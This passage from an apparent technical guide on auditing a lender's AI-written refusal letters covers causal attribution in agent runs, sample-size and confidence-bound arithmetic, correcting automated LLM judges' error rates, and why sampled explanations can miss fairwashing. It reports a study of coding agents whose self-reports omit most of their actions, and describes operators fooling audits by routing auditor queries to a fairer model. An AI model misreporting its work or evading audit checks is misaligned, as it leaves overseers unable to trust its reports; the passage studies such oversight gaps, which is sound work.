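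Letting the rest of the run continue creates a problem. The later steps also make random choices, and the auditor can either draw new ones or reuse the originals. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* shows how much depends on this, using a chain of four steps whose causes Mahale fixed in advance. Dressed up as a loan decision, it runs as follows:

1. A greeting is 0 or 1 at random and affects nothing.
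2. A policy lookup returns a lenient policy (0) or a strict one (1) at random.
3. A formatting step is 0 or 1 at random and affects nothing.
4. A final call copies the lookup's result 90% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time.

The outcome is half the lookup plus half the final call, so 0 is a clear approval and 1 a clear refusal. In the original run the lookup and the final call were both 1, and the outcome was 1. The table shows how far the average outcome moves when the auditor redraws one step:

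| Step redrawn | Fresh randomness afterwards | Original randomness reused |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 |
| Policy lookup | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Formatting | −0.05 | 0 |
| Final call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, redrawing the greeting also redraws the lookup. The lookup is then strict only half the time, and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Redrawing the lookup itself also gives 0.5. The greeting, which does nothing, therefore has the same measured effect as the step that decided the case. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so running it more times would not help.

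Reusing the original random choices fixes that. After a new greeting, the lookup and the final call stay the same, so the effect is zero. After a new lookup, the final call still copies it, and the average outcome is 0.5.

But an effect of zero can still mislead. On about one run in ten, the original random choice made the final call reverse the lookup, which means a strict lookup produces a lenient final call and vice versa. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so redrawing the lookup has exactly zero effect, even though the lookup is still the decisive step. The auditor can detect this by holding the final call at its recorded value and redrawing only the lookup, which moves the average outcome from 0.5 to 0.25. The two effects cancel completely only because the lookup and the final call have equal weight, which Mahale kept as the worst case for the method.

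A zero is also meaningless when redrawing a step can't change its result. If the lender has a fixed rule of refusing every applicant who scores below 600, redrawing that step gives the same result every time, however important the rule is. The auditor should report how often the redrawn action differed from the original. For a step with a fixed result, the auditor should change the rule or its input instead of redrawing the step.

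Shah's solution keeps the fresh randomness and picks the latest step whose redrawing still has a clear effect, which Shah calls the point of commitment. In 60 runs of the four-step chain, this rule always chose the final call. With reused randomness, the lookup had the largest effect in 52 of those runs. Both answers are defensible, because the outcome became settled at the final call but depended most on the lookup. Auditors have to specify in their report which of these they mean by "caused".

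Steps can also cause a bad outcome only in combination, for example if the model both misreads the bureau's reply and retrieves the wrong policy. Shah tested a case like this with two steps. Their effects, measured one at a time, added up to more than the total effect. The Shapley value, which SHAP also uses, split the total of 0.91 almost evenly, giving the steps 0.44 and 0.45.

All these results come from small artificial chains or simulated tools. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether real companies' records would lead a reader to the steps that mattered. It would rank steps by signals that existing monitoring tools display, such as how long a step took and how much text it produced, and compare those rankings with the causal ranking. Mahale predicted a poor match but did not run the experiment because no live regulated system was available. The proposal is therefore not evidence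 about whether ordinary logs point to the right step.

### Divergences with innocent causes

A log and an explanation can disagree even if no one has hidden anything. A wrong letter is still wrong if the cause was innocent, but the cause affects what the auditor should say about the lender.

*Random variation.* The lender's model may write a different letter each time. If 14 of 20 letters generated from the March file cite the credit history, any one letter had about a 30% chance of leaving it out. The auditor should also replay the unchanged file many times to learn how often the decision changes anyway, since an effect smaller than that variation is not worth reporting. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with fixed random choices gave identical results on replay, while hosted models did not.

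*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports on their own work with logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. On average, a report mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. Most of these omissions are expected, because a report of every action would be as long as the log. Omission was also a poor warning sign, because reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where a developer later had to correct the agent's code than in other sessions. An auditor should therefore count an omission only when the missing factor could have changed the decision.

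*A new model version.* If the September model wrote the letter, the auditor can have the March model write several letters from the same inputs. If most of those mention the credit history and the September model's letters do not, the update is a likely explanation.

*Errors by an automated judge.* In an audit of thousands of files, another language model will probably compare the logs with the explanations. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three language models as judges of mathematical reasoning that people had marked correct at every step. The judges wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of the steps when shown them singly, and reported an error in 40% to 55% of the chains when shown them whole. When 70% of the middle steps were removed, they still gave completeness scores averaging around 3 out of 4. The models were not the newest, and the results may not carry over from mathematics to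 loan files, but a judge with both weaknesses could flag sound explanations and still overlook a missing postcode.

Judges do better on a narrower question. When Arcuschin and colleagues asked whether a chain of thought cited a particular factor as a reason, the judge they used matched human readers 84% of the time, and the best judges reached 90%. Their judge erred more often by finding a factor that the human readers did not think the text had used, sometimes because the text mentioned it only to dismiss it. A judge that makes this mistake would treat "the applicant's district should not affect this decision" as an admission that the district did affect it, and the auditor would miss a case of undisclosed influence. Someone should read a sample of the files in which the judge found nothing wrong, as well as the ones it flagged.

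## Choosing how many decisions to check

Checking one refusal thoroughly can take 160 runs of the model, if the auditor makes seven altered versions of the file and runs each of them and the original twenty times. Few auditors could do that for all 50,000 refusals, so most have to check a sample and decide how large it should be.

### Settling what counts before drawing a case

The population is the set of decisions the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. Here it is the year's 50,000 refusals, treated for now as coming from one model version. The unit is one refusal, with its log entry and its letter, so a person who was refused twice counts twice.

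The definition of a failure should be precise enough that two people would classify the same file the same way. For this audit, a refusal fails if its letter cites a factor that had no effect on the decision, or omits one that would have reversed the decision by itself. Our applicant's letter fails on both counts. Auditors should settle the definition before reading the files, because afterwards they will be tempted to excuse the awkward ones.

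The definition also needs tolerances. In its guidelines for checking mortgage lenders' records, FFIEC (2017), a council of American bank regulators, tells examiners to ignore discrepancies of up to three days in an application date or $1,000 in a loan amount. For the lender, the natural tolerance is the ordinary variation between reruns.

*AS 2315* is the main American standard on sampling in financial audits, issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales should therefore start from shipping documents, and the lender's auditor should draw from the numbered receipts that applicants hold, not from the lender's log. Under the standard, a selected item that the auditor cannot check ordinarily counts as a failure, so six missing files in an otherwise clean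 sample of 300 would give an estimated failure rate of 2%.

### Drawing at random after the log is fixed

The formulas below work only if the auditor selects the cases at random. If the lender supplies 300 "typical" files, their failure rate may be a poor estimate of the rate among the other 49,700. Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, calls sampling statistical only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results.

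A lender that knew in advance which cases the auditor would pick could handle those carefully and neglect the rest. The lender should therefore lodge its commitment to the log before the auditor chooses any cases. The auditor then generates the case numbers from something neither side controls, such as the next national lottery draw, so that both can verify the list.

A commitment does not protect explanations that the lender has not yet written. If the lender learns that case 31,407 is in the sample before writing the letter for that case, it can write the letter more carefully than usual. The auditor should use letters the lender has already sent, or run the usual letter-writing process directly.

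### How many cases it takes to meet one failure

Suppose a share *p* of the refusals are failures. One randomly drawn refusal is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of meeting at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Setting this to 95% and solving gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| True failure rate | Failures among 50,000 refusals | Cases needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
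|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 59 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 149 |
| 1% | 500 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2,995 |

At 160 runs each, 149 cases take about 24,000 runs of the model and 2,995 take about 480,000.

The formula treats the draws as independent, but the auditor never draws the same refusal twice. Correcting for this changes the last figure to about 2,900 and barely changes the others. A lender with five million refusals would need almost the same sample sizes. The PCAOB likewise notes that population size has virtually no effect unless the population is very small.

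### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the auditor checks 300 refusals and finds no failures. The same reasoning gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials in which nobody suffers a side effect. They find the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

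*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a sample of 300 cases contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the sample size and gives 1%. Among 50,000 refusals, there could therefore still be as many as about 500 failures.

The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. It means that if the rate were 1% or more, a sample this clean would turn up at most about one time in twenty. A few failures raise it quickly:

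| Failures found in 300 | Best estimate | Upper bound | Refusals at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | about 500 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | about 790 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | about 1,040 |

Financial auditors compare such results with a *tolerable rate*, the highest failure rate they will accept, which they set in advance. In PCAOB's example the tolerable rate is 5%. An auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may accept the population, since the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. Two or more failures make the risk too high. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, but the upper bound is then about 10%.

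Sixty cases would be too few for the lender. The standard's 5% applies to lapses in internal controls, many of which do no damage, such as a missing signature on a proper payment. A false letter misleads the person who receives it, and 5% of the lender's refusals is 2,500 people.

### Checks that miss failures

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a review guide from medicine, suggests that when a study reports "zero events", readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for events as well as how many patients they studied.

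If a check catches only 60% of real divergences, a 2% failure rate appears as 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%. Using 1.2% in the formula raises the required sample from 149 to 249. The upper bound on the failure rate after a clean sample of 300 also rises, from 1% to about 1.7%, or roughly 830 refusals.

Automated checks can be much worse than that. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checking customer-facing agents in real use caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. With such a check, the auditor would need 748 cases to have a 95% chance of detecting a 2% failure rate. The checker flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained defects, and no statistical correction can recover the failure rate from zero flags.

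### Getting the true rate back from the flags

Checks also raise false alarms. Suppose the auditor runs an automated checker on 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are real failures. It catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases:

- 12 of the 20 real failures get a flag, and 8 do not.
- 49 of the 980 sound cases get a flag.

The auditor sees 61 flags, of which about one in five is real. Reporting a failure rate of 6.1% would triple the true figure.

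If the auditor knows both error rates, a little algebra recovers it. With *s* for the share of failures caught and *f* for the share of sound cases wrongly flagged, the expected flag rate is *F* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

*p* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.061 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.02.

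The trouble is that nobody knows the error rates exactly, and small mistakes in the false-alarm rate do a lot of damage. With the same 61 flags:

| Assumed share of failures caught | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated failure rate | Estimated failures among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 3.8% | 1,875 |
| 60% | 5% | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 6% | 0.2% | 93 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.4% | 1,222 |
| 70% | 5% | 1.7% | 846 |

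If the assumed false-alarm rate is 7%, the estimate is negative, and analysts usually report it as zero. A lender that persuades the auditor to assume 7% instead of 5% can therefore remove 1,000 false letters from the reported estimate without changing a file.

Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes many cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a classifier that judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, but with so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 9%. That range is far too wide for a lender whose true failure rate is 2%.

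Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that carries all of this uncertainty into the estimate. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance is

[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of cases the checker examined, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of sound and failed cases that people checked by hand to measure the error rates. Suppose the auditor checks 300 random refusals by hand, and 294 are sound and 6 are failures. The 95% margins are then roughly:

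| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Checker on 1,000 refusals, corrected using the 300 hand checks | 2% ± 5.4 points |
| Checker on all 50,000 refusals, corrected the same way | 2% ± 4.7 points |
| The 300 hand checks by themselves | 2% ± 1.6 points |

So using the checker this way is worse than ignoring it, and running it on every refusal hardly helps. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected checker beats the same number of hand checks. By their formula, when the failure rate is 2%, a checker that is equally accurate on sound and failed cases would have to be right about 98% of the time to do so. They tested seven language models on a set of human preferences, and none was accurate enough for that task, though one was accurate enough for an easier task.

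*Prediction-powered inference* uses both sources of evidence more efficiently. It starts from the hand-checked rate and adjusts it by the difference between the flag rate among all cases and the flag rate among the hand-checked cases. The adjustment can shrink towards zero when the checker is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this approach held up better than the Rogan–Gladen correction as checkers got worse.

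Correcting for an automatic scorer's errors sometimes leaves no clear difference to report. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), two test conditions differed by 11.3 percentage points when scored automatically. The correction cut the gap to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, which includes zero.

The lender's auditor can more simply examine all 61 flagged cases by hand, which removes the false alarms and leaves 12 confirmed failures. Dividing 12 by the 60% catch rate gives an estimated 20 failures in total, without needing the false-alarm rate. The auditor still has to estimate the catch rate, for instance by also examining some of the unflagged cases.

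### Simple, stratified, targeted and sequential samples

A *simple random sample*, in which every refusal has the same chance of selection, is the easiest plan to defend and should be the default. The most common mistake is to draw cases in bunches for convenience, such as 30 refusals from each of ten days. Cases from the same day may share a fault, such as a bad update to the model's instructions, so they carry less information than independent ones. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains the correction for animals from the same herd. The effective sample size is the number of cases drawn divided by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number drawn from each bunch and ρ measures how alike cases in a bunch are. With *b* = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 refusals carry as much information as 77 independent ones, and the bound after a clean sample rises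 from 1% to 3.8%.

To draw a *stratified sample*, the auditor divides the population into groups and selects cases randomly from each. The PCAOB notes that this can reduce the sample size if the cases within each group are similar. The auditor then projects each group's result separately and adds the projections.

A *risk-targeted sample* concentrates on the cases most likely to be failures. American bank examiners use this kind of sample when they look for discrimination. Under FDIC's *IV. Fair Lending* (2012), if a lender has refused more than 150 applicants from a protected group, examiners review between 75 and 150 of those refusals. They pick the files by judgment, favoring "marginal" ones, such as a refusal for a high debt ratio that the applicant's savings could easily have reduced. This works well for finding violations, but not for estimating how common they are.

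The auditor can have both by targeting with known probabilities. If the checker runs on all 50,000 refusals, it flags 3,050, of which 600 are real failures, and misses 400 among the other 46,950. Suppose the auditor draws 150 cases at random from each group, and finds 30 failures among the flagged cases and 1 among the unflagged:

- Flagged: 30/150 × 3,050 = 610
- Unflagged: 1/150 × 46,950 = 313

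The estimated total is 923 failures, or 1.8%. This plan found 31 failures for the auditor to study, while a simple random sample of 300 would have found about 6. It doesn't estimate the overall rate much more precisely, because a second failure among the unflagged cases would have raised the estimate to 2.5%. Dividing 31 by 300 gives 10%, which greatly overstates the overall rate.

*Sequential samples* let the auditor stop early. FFIEC's guidelines use two stages. For a mortgage lender with between 501 and 100,000 entries in its register, examiners first check 35 against the loan files. They can stop if no data field has more than one error. Otherwise they extend the sample to 79 entries, and the lender must normally correct a field throughout the register if it has four or more errors. Stopping early reduces the number of entries to check, but the procedure is lenient. A field with errors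 in 5% of entries would pass the first stage 47% of the time and, over both stages, would avoid reaching the four-error threshold 58% of the time.

An auditor who looks at the results after every case, and stops as soon as the ordinary bound is good enough, will wrongly pass a lender more than 5% of the time. *Confidence sequences* avoid this because they stay valid however often the auditor looks. *RiLACS* (2021) shows how election auditors can use them to check ballots until the outcome is clear, and *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts them to company accounts.

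Their method treats the audit as a series of bets. To test whether the lender's failure rate is 2% or more, the auditor starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that each case is sound, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 2%. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who reaches €20 can reject a failure rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. An auditor who stakes everything each time reaches €20 after 149 sound cases, the same number as before, but loses it all after a single failure. Staking half each time takes 296 sound cases if none fail, and each failure adds about 68 more. Shekhar and colleagues adjust the stakes as the results come in.

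They also let an AI system's risk scores influence which items the auditor draws. Good scores shorten the audit, and the guarantee holds even if the scores are useless, because the calculation accounts for each item's chance of selection. Few auditors should attempt this alone. Under GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), American government auditors should generally consult a specialist when their samples involve complex statistics.

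### Small groups and new model versions

A low overall failure rate can hide a very high rate in a small group. Suppose 500 of the lender's refusals, or 1%, went to people in three poor districts, and half of their letters were false. Those 250 false letters would be only 0.5% of the total. If every letter sent there were false, the overall rate could still be only 1%. A random sample of 300 would include an average of three people from those districts, and 22% of the time it would miss all 250 false letters.

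The auditor can fix this by sampling such groups separately. If 59 cases from the three districts show no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the districts' own failure rate is below 5%. Doing this for twenty groups takes 1,180 cases, and the auditor should expect up to one of the twenty bounds to be too low. To be 95% confident in all twenty together, the auditor needs 117 cases without a failure from each group, or 2,340 in total. An auditor who can't check that many should choose the groups where a failure would be most serious, and name the ones left out.

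Each new model version should be treated as a new population, because a clean sample from the old version is no evidence of how the new one behaves. Suppose the lender switched versions during the year, and the new version made 10,000 of the 50,000 refusals. A clean random sample of 300 would include about 60 refusals from the new version, so the bound for that version would be about 5%, not 1%. A change to the model's standing instructions or cut-off score also creates a new population. FFIEC's examiners may already draw separate samples from a lender's different data systems, and the lender's auditor should likewise sample each version separately.

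The checker's error rates may not carry over from one model to another either. Fiedler measured how well language models could tell right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is worthless and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one checker scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Using one model's error rates for another could even make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. If the lender's new version writes letters in a different style, and the checker's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 7%, an auditor who keeps using the old figure will estimate a failure rate of 5.6% when the true rate is still 2%.

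## What sampled explanations cannot establish

An auditor can use the sampling formulas to calculate how many letters to check, but the formulas work only if someone can determine whether each letter is true. Our applicant has one letter and no access to the model. A consumer group might collect thousands of letters and still be unable to determine which are true.

### One letter proves very little

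*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a refused applicant to someone a nightclub bouncer turns away because of skin colour. The bouncer hides this by inventing a reason the person is likely to accept.

In their formal version, each applicant's file has two parts: legitimate details *l*, such as income, and details *h* whose use the operator wants to hide, such as postcode. A classifier is legitimate if changing *h* alone never changes its decision. An applicant who gets a letter can check that it describes their own details and that the reason fits the decision. They can't check whether the same reason leads to the same decision for everybody else. A discriminating lender can exploit this in three steps:

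1. Decide the case with the real classifier, which uses the postcode.
2. Find a substitute classifier that uses only *l* and reaches the same decision for this one applicant.
3. Explain the substitute, and send that explanation with the real decision.

Step 2 always works, because the substitute has to match only one decision, and exactly half of all possible classifiers that ignore postcode would refuse this applicant. The lender makes a new substitute for each letter, whereas fairwashing uses one substitute for everybody.

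The trick produces explanations that contradict each other. In the journal version, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) imagine a club that admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. The club tells a disguised 62-year-old that it does not admit people in disguise, and tells a disguised 49-year-old that it does. Each might believe the explanation they got until they compared it with the other's.

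Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an *incoherent pair* if they have the same legitimate details but get different decisions. They prove that every classifier that uses the hidden details has at least one such pair, and that a legitimate classifier has none. Our applicant would therefore need to find somebody across town with the same income, credit history and other details who got the loan. Failing to find one would prove nothing, since nobody can search every possible combination. (The proof also assumes that a classifier always gives the same file the same decision. With a language model, the auditor would have to rerun both files before calling the pair incoherent.)

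### How often an observer finds a contradiction

To see how hard the search is, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit records, which describe 1,000 bank customers by 24 features. They treated four of the features as hidden. For each of 50 customers, they replaced the hidden values with those of each of the other 49 in turn and counted how often the prediction changed.

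| Details swapped | Predictions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a change |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 201 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |

The last column uses the usual sampling formula. Le Merrer and Trédan report higher figures, from 160 to 2,555 pairs, but those match a 99.9% chance rather than the 99% they state. Putting a random value into one hidden feature changed 8.09% of predictions but also produced odd profiles that an operator might recognise as fake.

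They conclude that an isolated user has little hope of detecting the trick. That is true of users, who can't submit hundreds of loan applications and may face limits on their queries, but an auditor has a better chance. The percentages also measure how much the networks relied on the hidden details, and swapping sex changed few predictions because the networks relied on it very little. A model that decided by sex alone would treat half of all random pairs differently. When the auditor earlier ran 1,000 applications with two postcodes each, 8% of the decisions changed. At that rate, testing 56 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one changed decision.

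The observer in this experiment never read an explanation, because the decisions alone reveal an incoherent pair.

### Checking many explanations against many decisions

A consumer group can't run paired tests, but it can pool the decisions and explanations its members received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases such a group would need. They assume the auditor gets a random set of cases, each with its decision and explanation, and can't choose the cases or look inside the model.

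They treat an explanation as a region plus a simple rule. "We refuse applicants who earn €25,000 to €35,000 and have under two years of credit history" names a region, and its rule is "refuse". An explanation of this kind, with one decision for the whole region, is called an anchor. LIME also fits the framework, because its formula is a rule for cases near the applicant's. Three quantities then describe a set of explanations:

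- *Local loss* is the share of cases in one explanation's region for which its rule gives the wrong decision. If *f* is the model, *g* the rule and *R* the region, it is the probability that *g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) for a random case *x*′ in *R*.
- *Explainability loss* is the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ, a limit the auditor chooses.
- *Locality*, written λ, is the smallest share of cases that any one explanation claims to cover.

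The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss within a tolerance of ε₂, and accepts some slack, ε₁, in the limit γ. Write ε for the larger of the two. For any auditing method, some model and set of anchors will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

*c*₀ / (ε λ^(1 − *c*₁ε)),

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. In the other direction, they give a method that succeeds with roughly

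1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. When the tolerances are small, both expressions grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, so explanations that cover half as many people take about twice as many cases to check.

The successful method splits the cases in two and tests each explanation from one half on the cases from the other half that fall in its region. This requires many cases in each region. An auditor with only a few per region cannot, in general, make up for the shortage by combining weak evidence from thousands of regions. The proof of this lower bound constructs models whose explanations differ in quality but which look the same to anyone who has seen only a few cases per region.

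Suppose each explanation covers a region spanning half the range of each of 20 independent features, and applicants are spread evenly over each range. The probability that another applicant falls inside that region is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Among 50,000 decisions, each explanation would have an average of about 0.05 other cases to test it against. About 2,300 explanations would have at least one such case, and only about 55 would have two or more.

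If 230 of those 2,300 explanations failed their test, the auditor could estimate an average error of 10%. The estimate would be the same whether every explanation was wrong for a tenth of its region or a tenth of the explanations were entirely false. With γ set at 20%, the explainability loss is zero in the first case and 10% in the second. Finding 60 cases inside one region to tell these possibilities apart would take about 63 million decisions, or more than 1,200 years of lending at 50,000 decisions a year.

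Real features are rarely independent, and many explanations are much broader. An anchor with three independent conditions, each true of half the applicants, covers an eighth of them, which leaves about 6,250 cases for testing it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that people can audit anchors on simple tables of data, but auditing becomes difficult with many features and complicated models. In an artificial example with *d* features, they prove that a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − *d*) of the cases. With 20 features, this limit is less than one case in a billion.

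An unfaithful explanation can also pass this audit. If nearly everyone with a low income and a short history lives in a poor district, the rule "refuse anyone with a low income and a short history" will fit almost every case it covers, even if the model uses only the district.

### Letting the auditor choose the cases

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only solution is to give auditors more access to the model. Even being able to submit chosen cases helps a lot. An auditor can take one explanation, make up 60 realistic applications that fall inside its region, and run them through the model. If the explanation's rule matches all 60 decisions, its local loss is below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

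Testing 60 randomly chosen explanations this way takes 3,600 runs. If none produces a mismatch, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all explanations have a local loss of 5% or more. The made-up applications have to resemble those of real applicants who would fall in the region, which is hard to ensure when almost no real applicants fall in it. The lender also has to run the applications through the model it actually uses.

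### Easier on average, if the operator tells the truth

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) reports a more hopeful result for an auditor who chooses each query and uses the explanations to find out whether a feature such as postcode ever affects a model's decisions. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. For such a model, one query is enough if the operator returns the closest case with a different decision. The shortest route to the cut-off changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so if the returned case has the same postcode as the queried one, postcode has no weight.

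For decision trees, the operator explains a decision by giving the path it took through the tree. In the worst case, the auditor needs a number of queries proportional to the number of branching points, but the average was far lower:

| Records | Branching points | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, depth 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit default, depth 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
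| Forest type, depth 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Similarly, anchors can be useless in the worst case, but typical ones cut the queries needed on the income data by more than half.

These results are consistent with the lower bound because the two papers ask different questions. Yadav and colleagues assume that the operator is truthful and use explanations to learn about the model, whereas Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how to check the explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that if the operator answers all queries from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can sample inside each anchor to check its claimed accuracy. By their formula, measuring that accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes 738 queries per anchor. The 60 checks above are enough only when every one matches. Finding a feature that changes 5% of decisions takes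 59 random pairs and no explanations, so Yadav and colleagues recommend testing random pairs when the operator is likely to lie.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely when the average case is manageable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality by the smallest region, so one tiny region can make their bounds enormous even if all the others are broad. Bressan and colleagues instead estimate the average decision in each region, which is what checking an anchor requires, and measure the squared error averaged over all cases. With *m* cases and a region that holds a share λ of them, the expected squared error is at most 7/(2*m*λ). For 50,000 cases and a region holding 1%, the bound is 0.007, which means a typical error of at most about 8 percentage points.

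Bressan and colleagues also limit how common small regions can be. At most a share 2λα of cases can have regions that contain a share λ or less of all cases, where α is the size of the largest set of cases in which no case lies in another's region. If α is 5, no more than 10% of cases have regions of 1% or smaller. The 20-feature regions overlap so little that α is very large and the limit is useless. Explanations that cover broad, overlapping groups can therefore be checked on average, but Bressan and colleagues read their results as further support for the negative finding about small regions.

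Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's bounds don't apply to SHAP. They leave it out because a SHAP explanation such as "income −30, history −40, postcode −50" has no region and no rule that could turn out wrong for a neighbour. This hardly makes SHAP safer, since its explanations make no checkable claim about anyone else.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an explanation, such as a set of SHAP values, rules out anything about a model's other decisions that the original decision left open. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP rules out nothing. For any finite list of other cases and any decisions on them, some tree makes all those decisions and still has the same SHAP values for the explained case. Collecting more explanations never helps. The same holds for anchors that allow exceptions, and for counterfactual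 explanations that may not be the closest possible. If people know that the tree is shallow, all three kinds of explanation become informative.

This applies to both honest and dishonest lenders. But the standard is strict, because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether a thousand explanations could make some models very unlikely without excluding any. They also cover only models that use tabular data, not language models that read whole files.

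### Limits that remain with perfect checks

An auditor with full access could properly test 300 random refusals, find no false letters, and still miss our applicant's false letter and hundreds of others like it. A sample can only be used to estimate how common false letters are overall, so an applicant who wants to know about their own refusal needs someone to test that refusal.

Explaining the applicant's own case may not be enough to overturn the decision either. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the example of a LIME explanation in which asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval. The model is probably wrong about somebody similar, but its decision on this applicant may still be right. Better evidence against the decision would be a mistake in the applicant's data, a decisive fact the model never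 considered, or disagreement among equally good models. If the lender trained 100 models by the same process and 35 would approve the applicant, then at least 35 of the 100 are wrong, whichever decision is correct.

Rare or targeted misconduct is also easy to miss. The lender might send false reasons only to ten applicants who once sued it. A random sample of 300 from 50,000 refusals would miss all ten about 94% of the time. An average can hide such cases even when it covers every applicant. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the common practice of averaging the size of a feature's SHAP values over a population and ignoring features with small averages. If postcode took 50 points off the scores of 500 applicants and had no effect on the other 49,500, its average would be half a point.

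The lender might also recognise the auditor's made-up applicants because they have no credit bureau history, and send their files to a version of the model that ignores postcode. Both applicants in every matched pair would then get the same decision. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses the worst case, in which the operator sees all the queries at once and knows that they come from an auditor. To detect manipulation, the auditor then needs independent knowledge of what honest answers would be, such as repayment records from another source.

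According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), that defence works only if the operator doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects. The paper proposes using cryptography to hide the queries. A lender could still run a fairer model on everything that arrived encrypted, so the auditor would still need something to compare the answers with. For our lender, the simplest comparison is with real refusals whose records it committed to before the audit. If the model that answers the auditor approves people whom the lender refused in March on the same inputs, more often than random variation would produce, the lender needs to explain the difference.

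A log and an explanation can also share an error that rerunning the decision will not reveal. Suppose the credit bureau sends the lender a court judgment against a different person with the same name as the applicant. The log records the judgment, the letter cites it, and removing it from the file reverses the decision. The letter is faithful and complete, so it would pass every test in the audit even though the judgment is not the applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people should be able to see the data used about them and try out corrected values. The applicant would spot this mistake at once, whereas an auditor would have to compare the file with the court's records.

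Finally, the results go out of date even if the lender never changes the model. In the earlier example, half the letters in three poor districts were false, but the overall failure rate was only 0.5% because those districts received 1% of refusals. If the lender advertises there the next year and their share of refusals rises to 10%, the overall failure rate rises to 5%.

### What a well-drawn sample does establish

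A random sample still supports some strong claims if the lender locked its log before the sample was drawn, the auditor tested the model that made the decisions, and the test reliably catches failures.

| Claim | Does a sample support it? |
|---|---|
| The lender has sent false letters. | Yes. One confirmed case is enough. |
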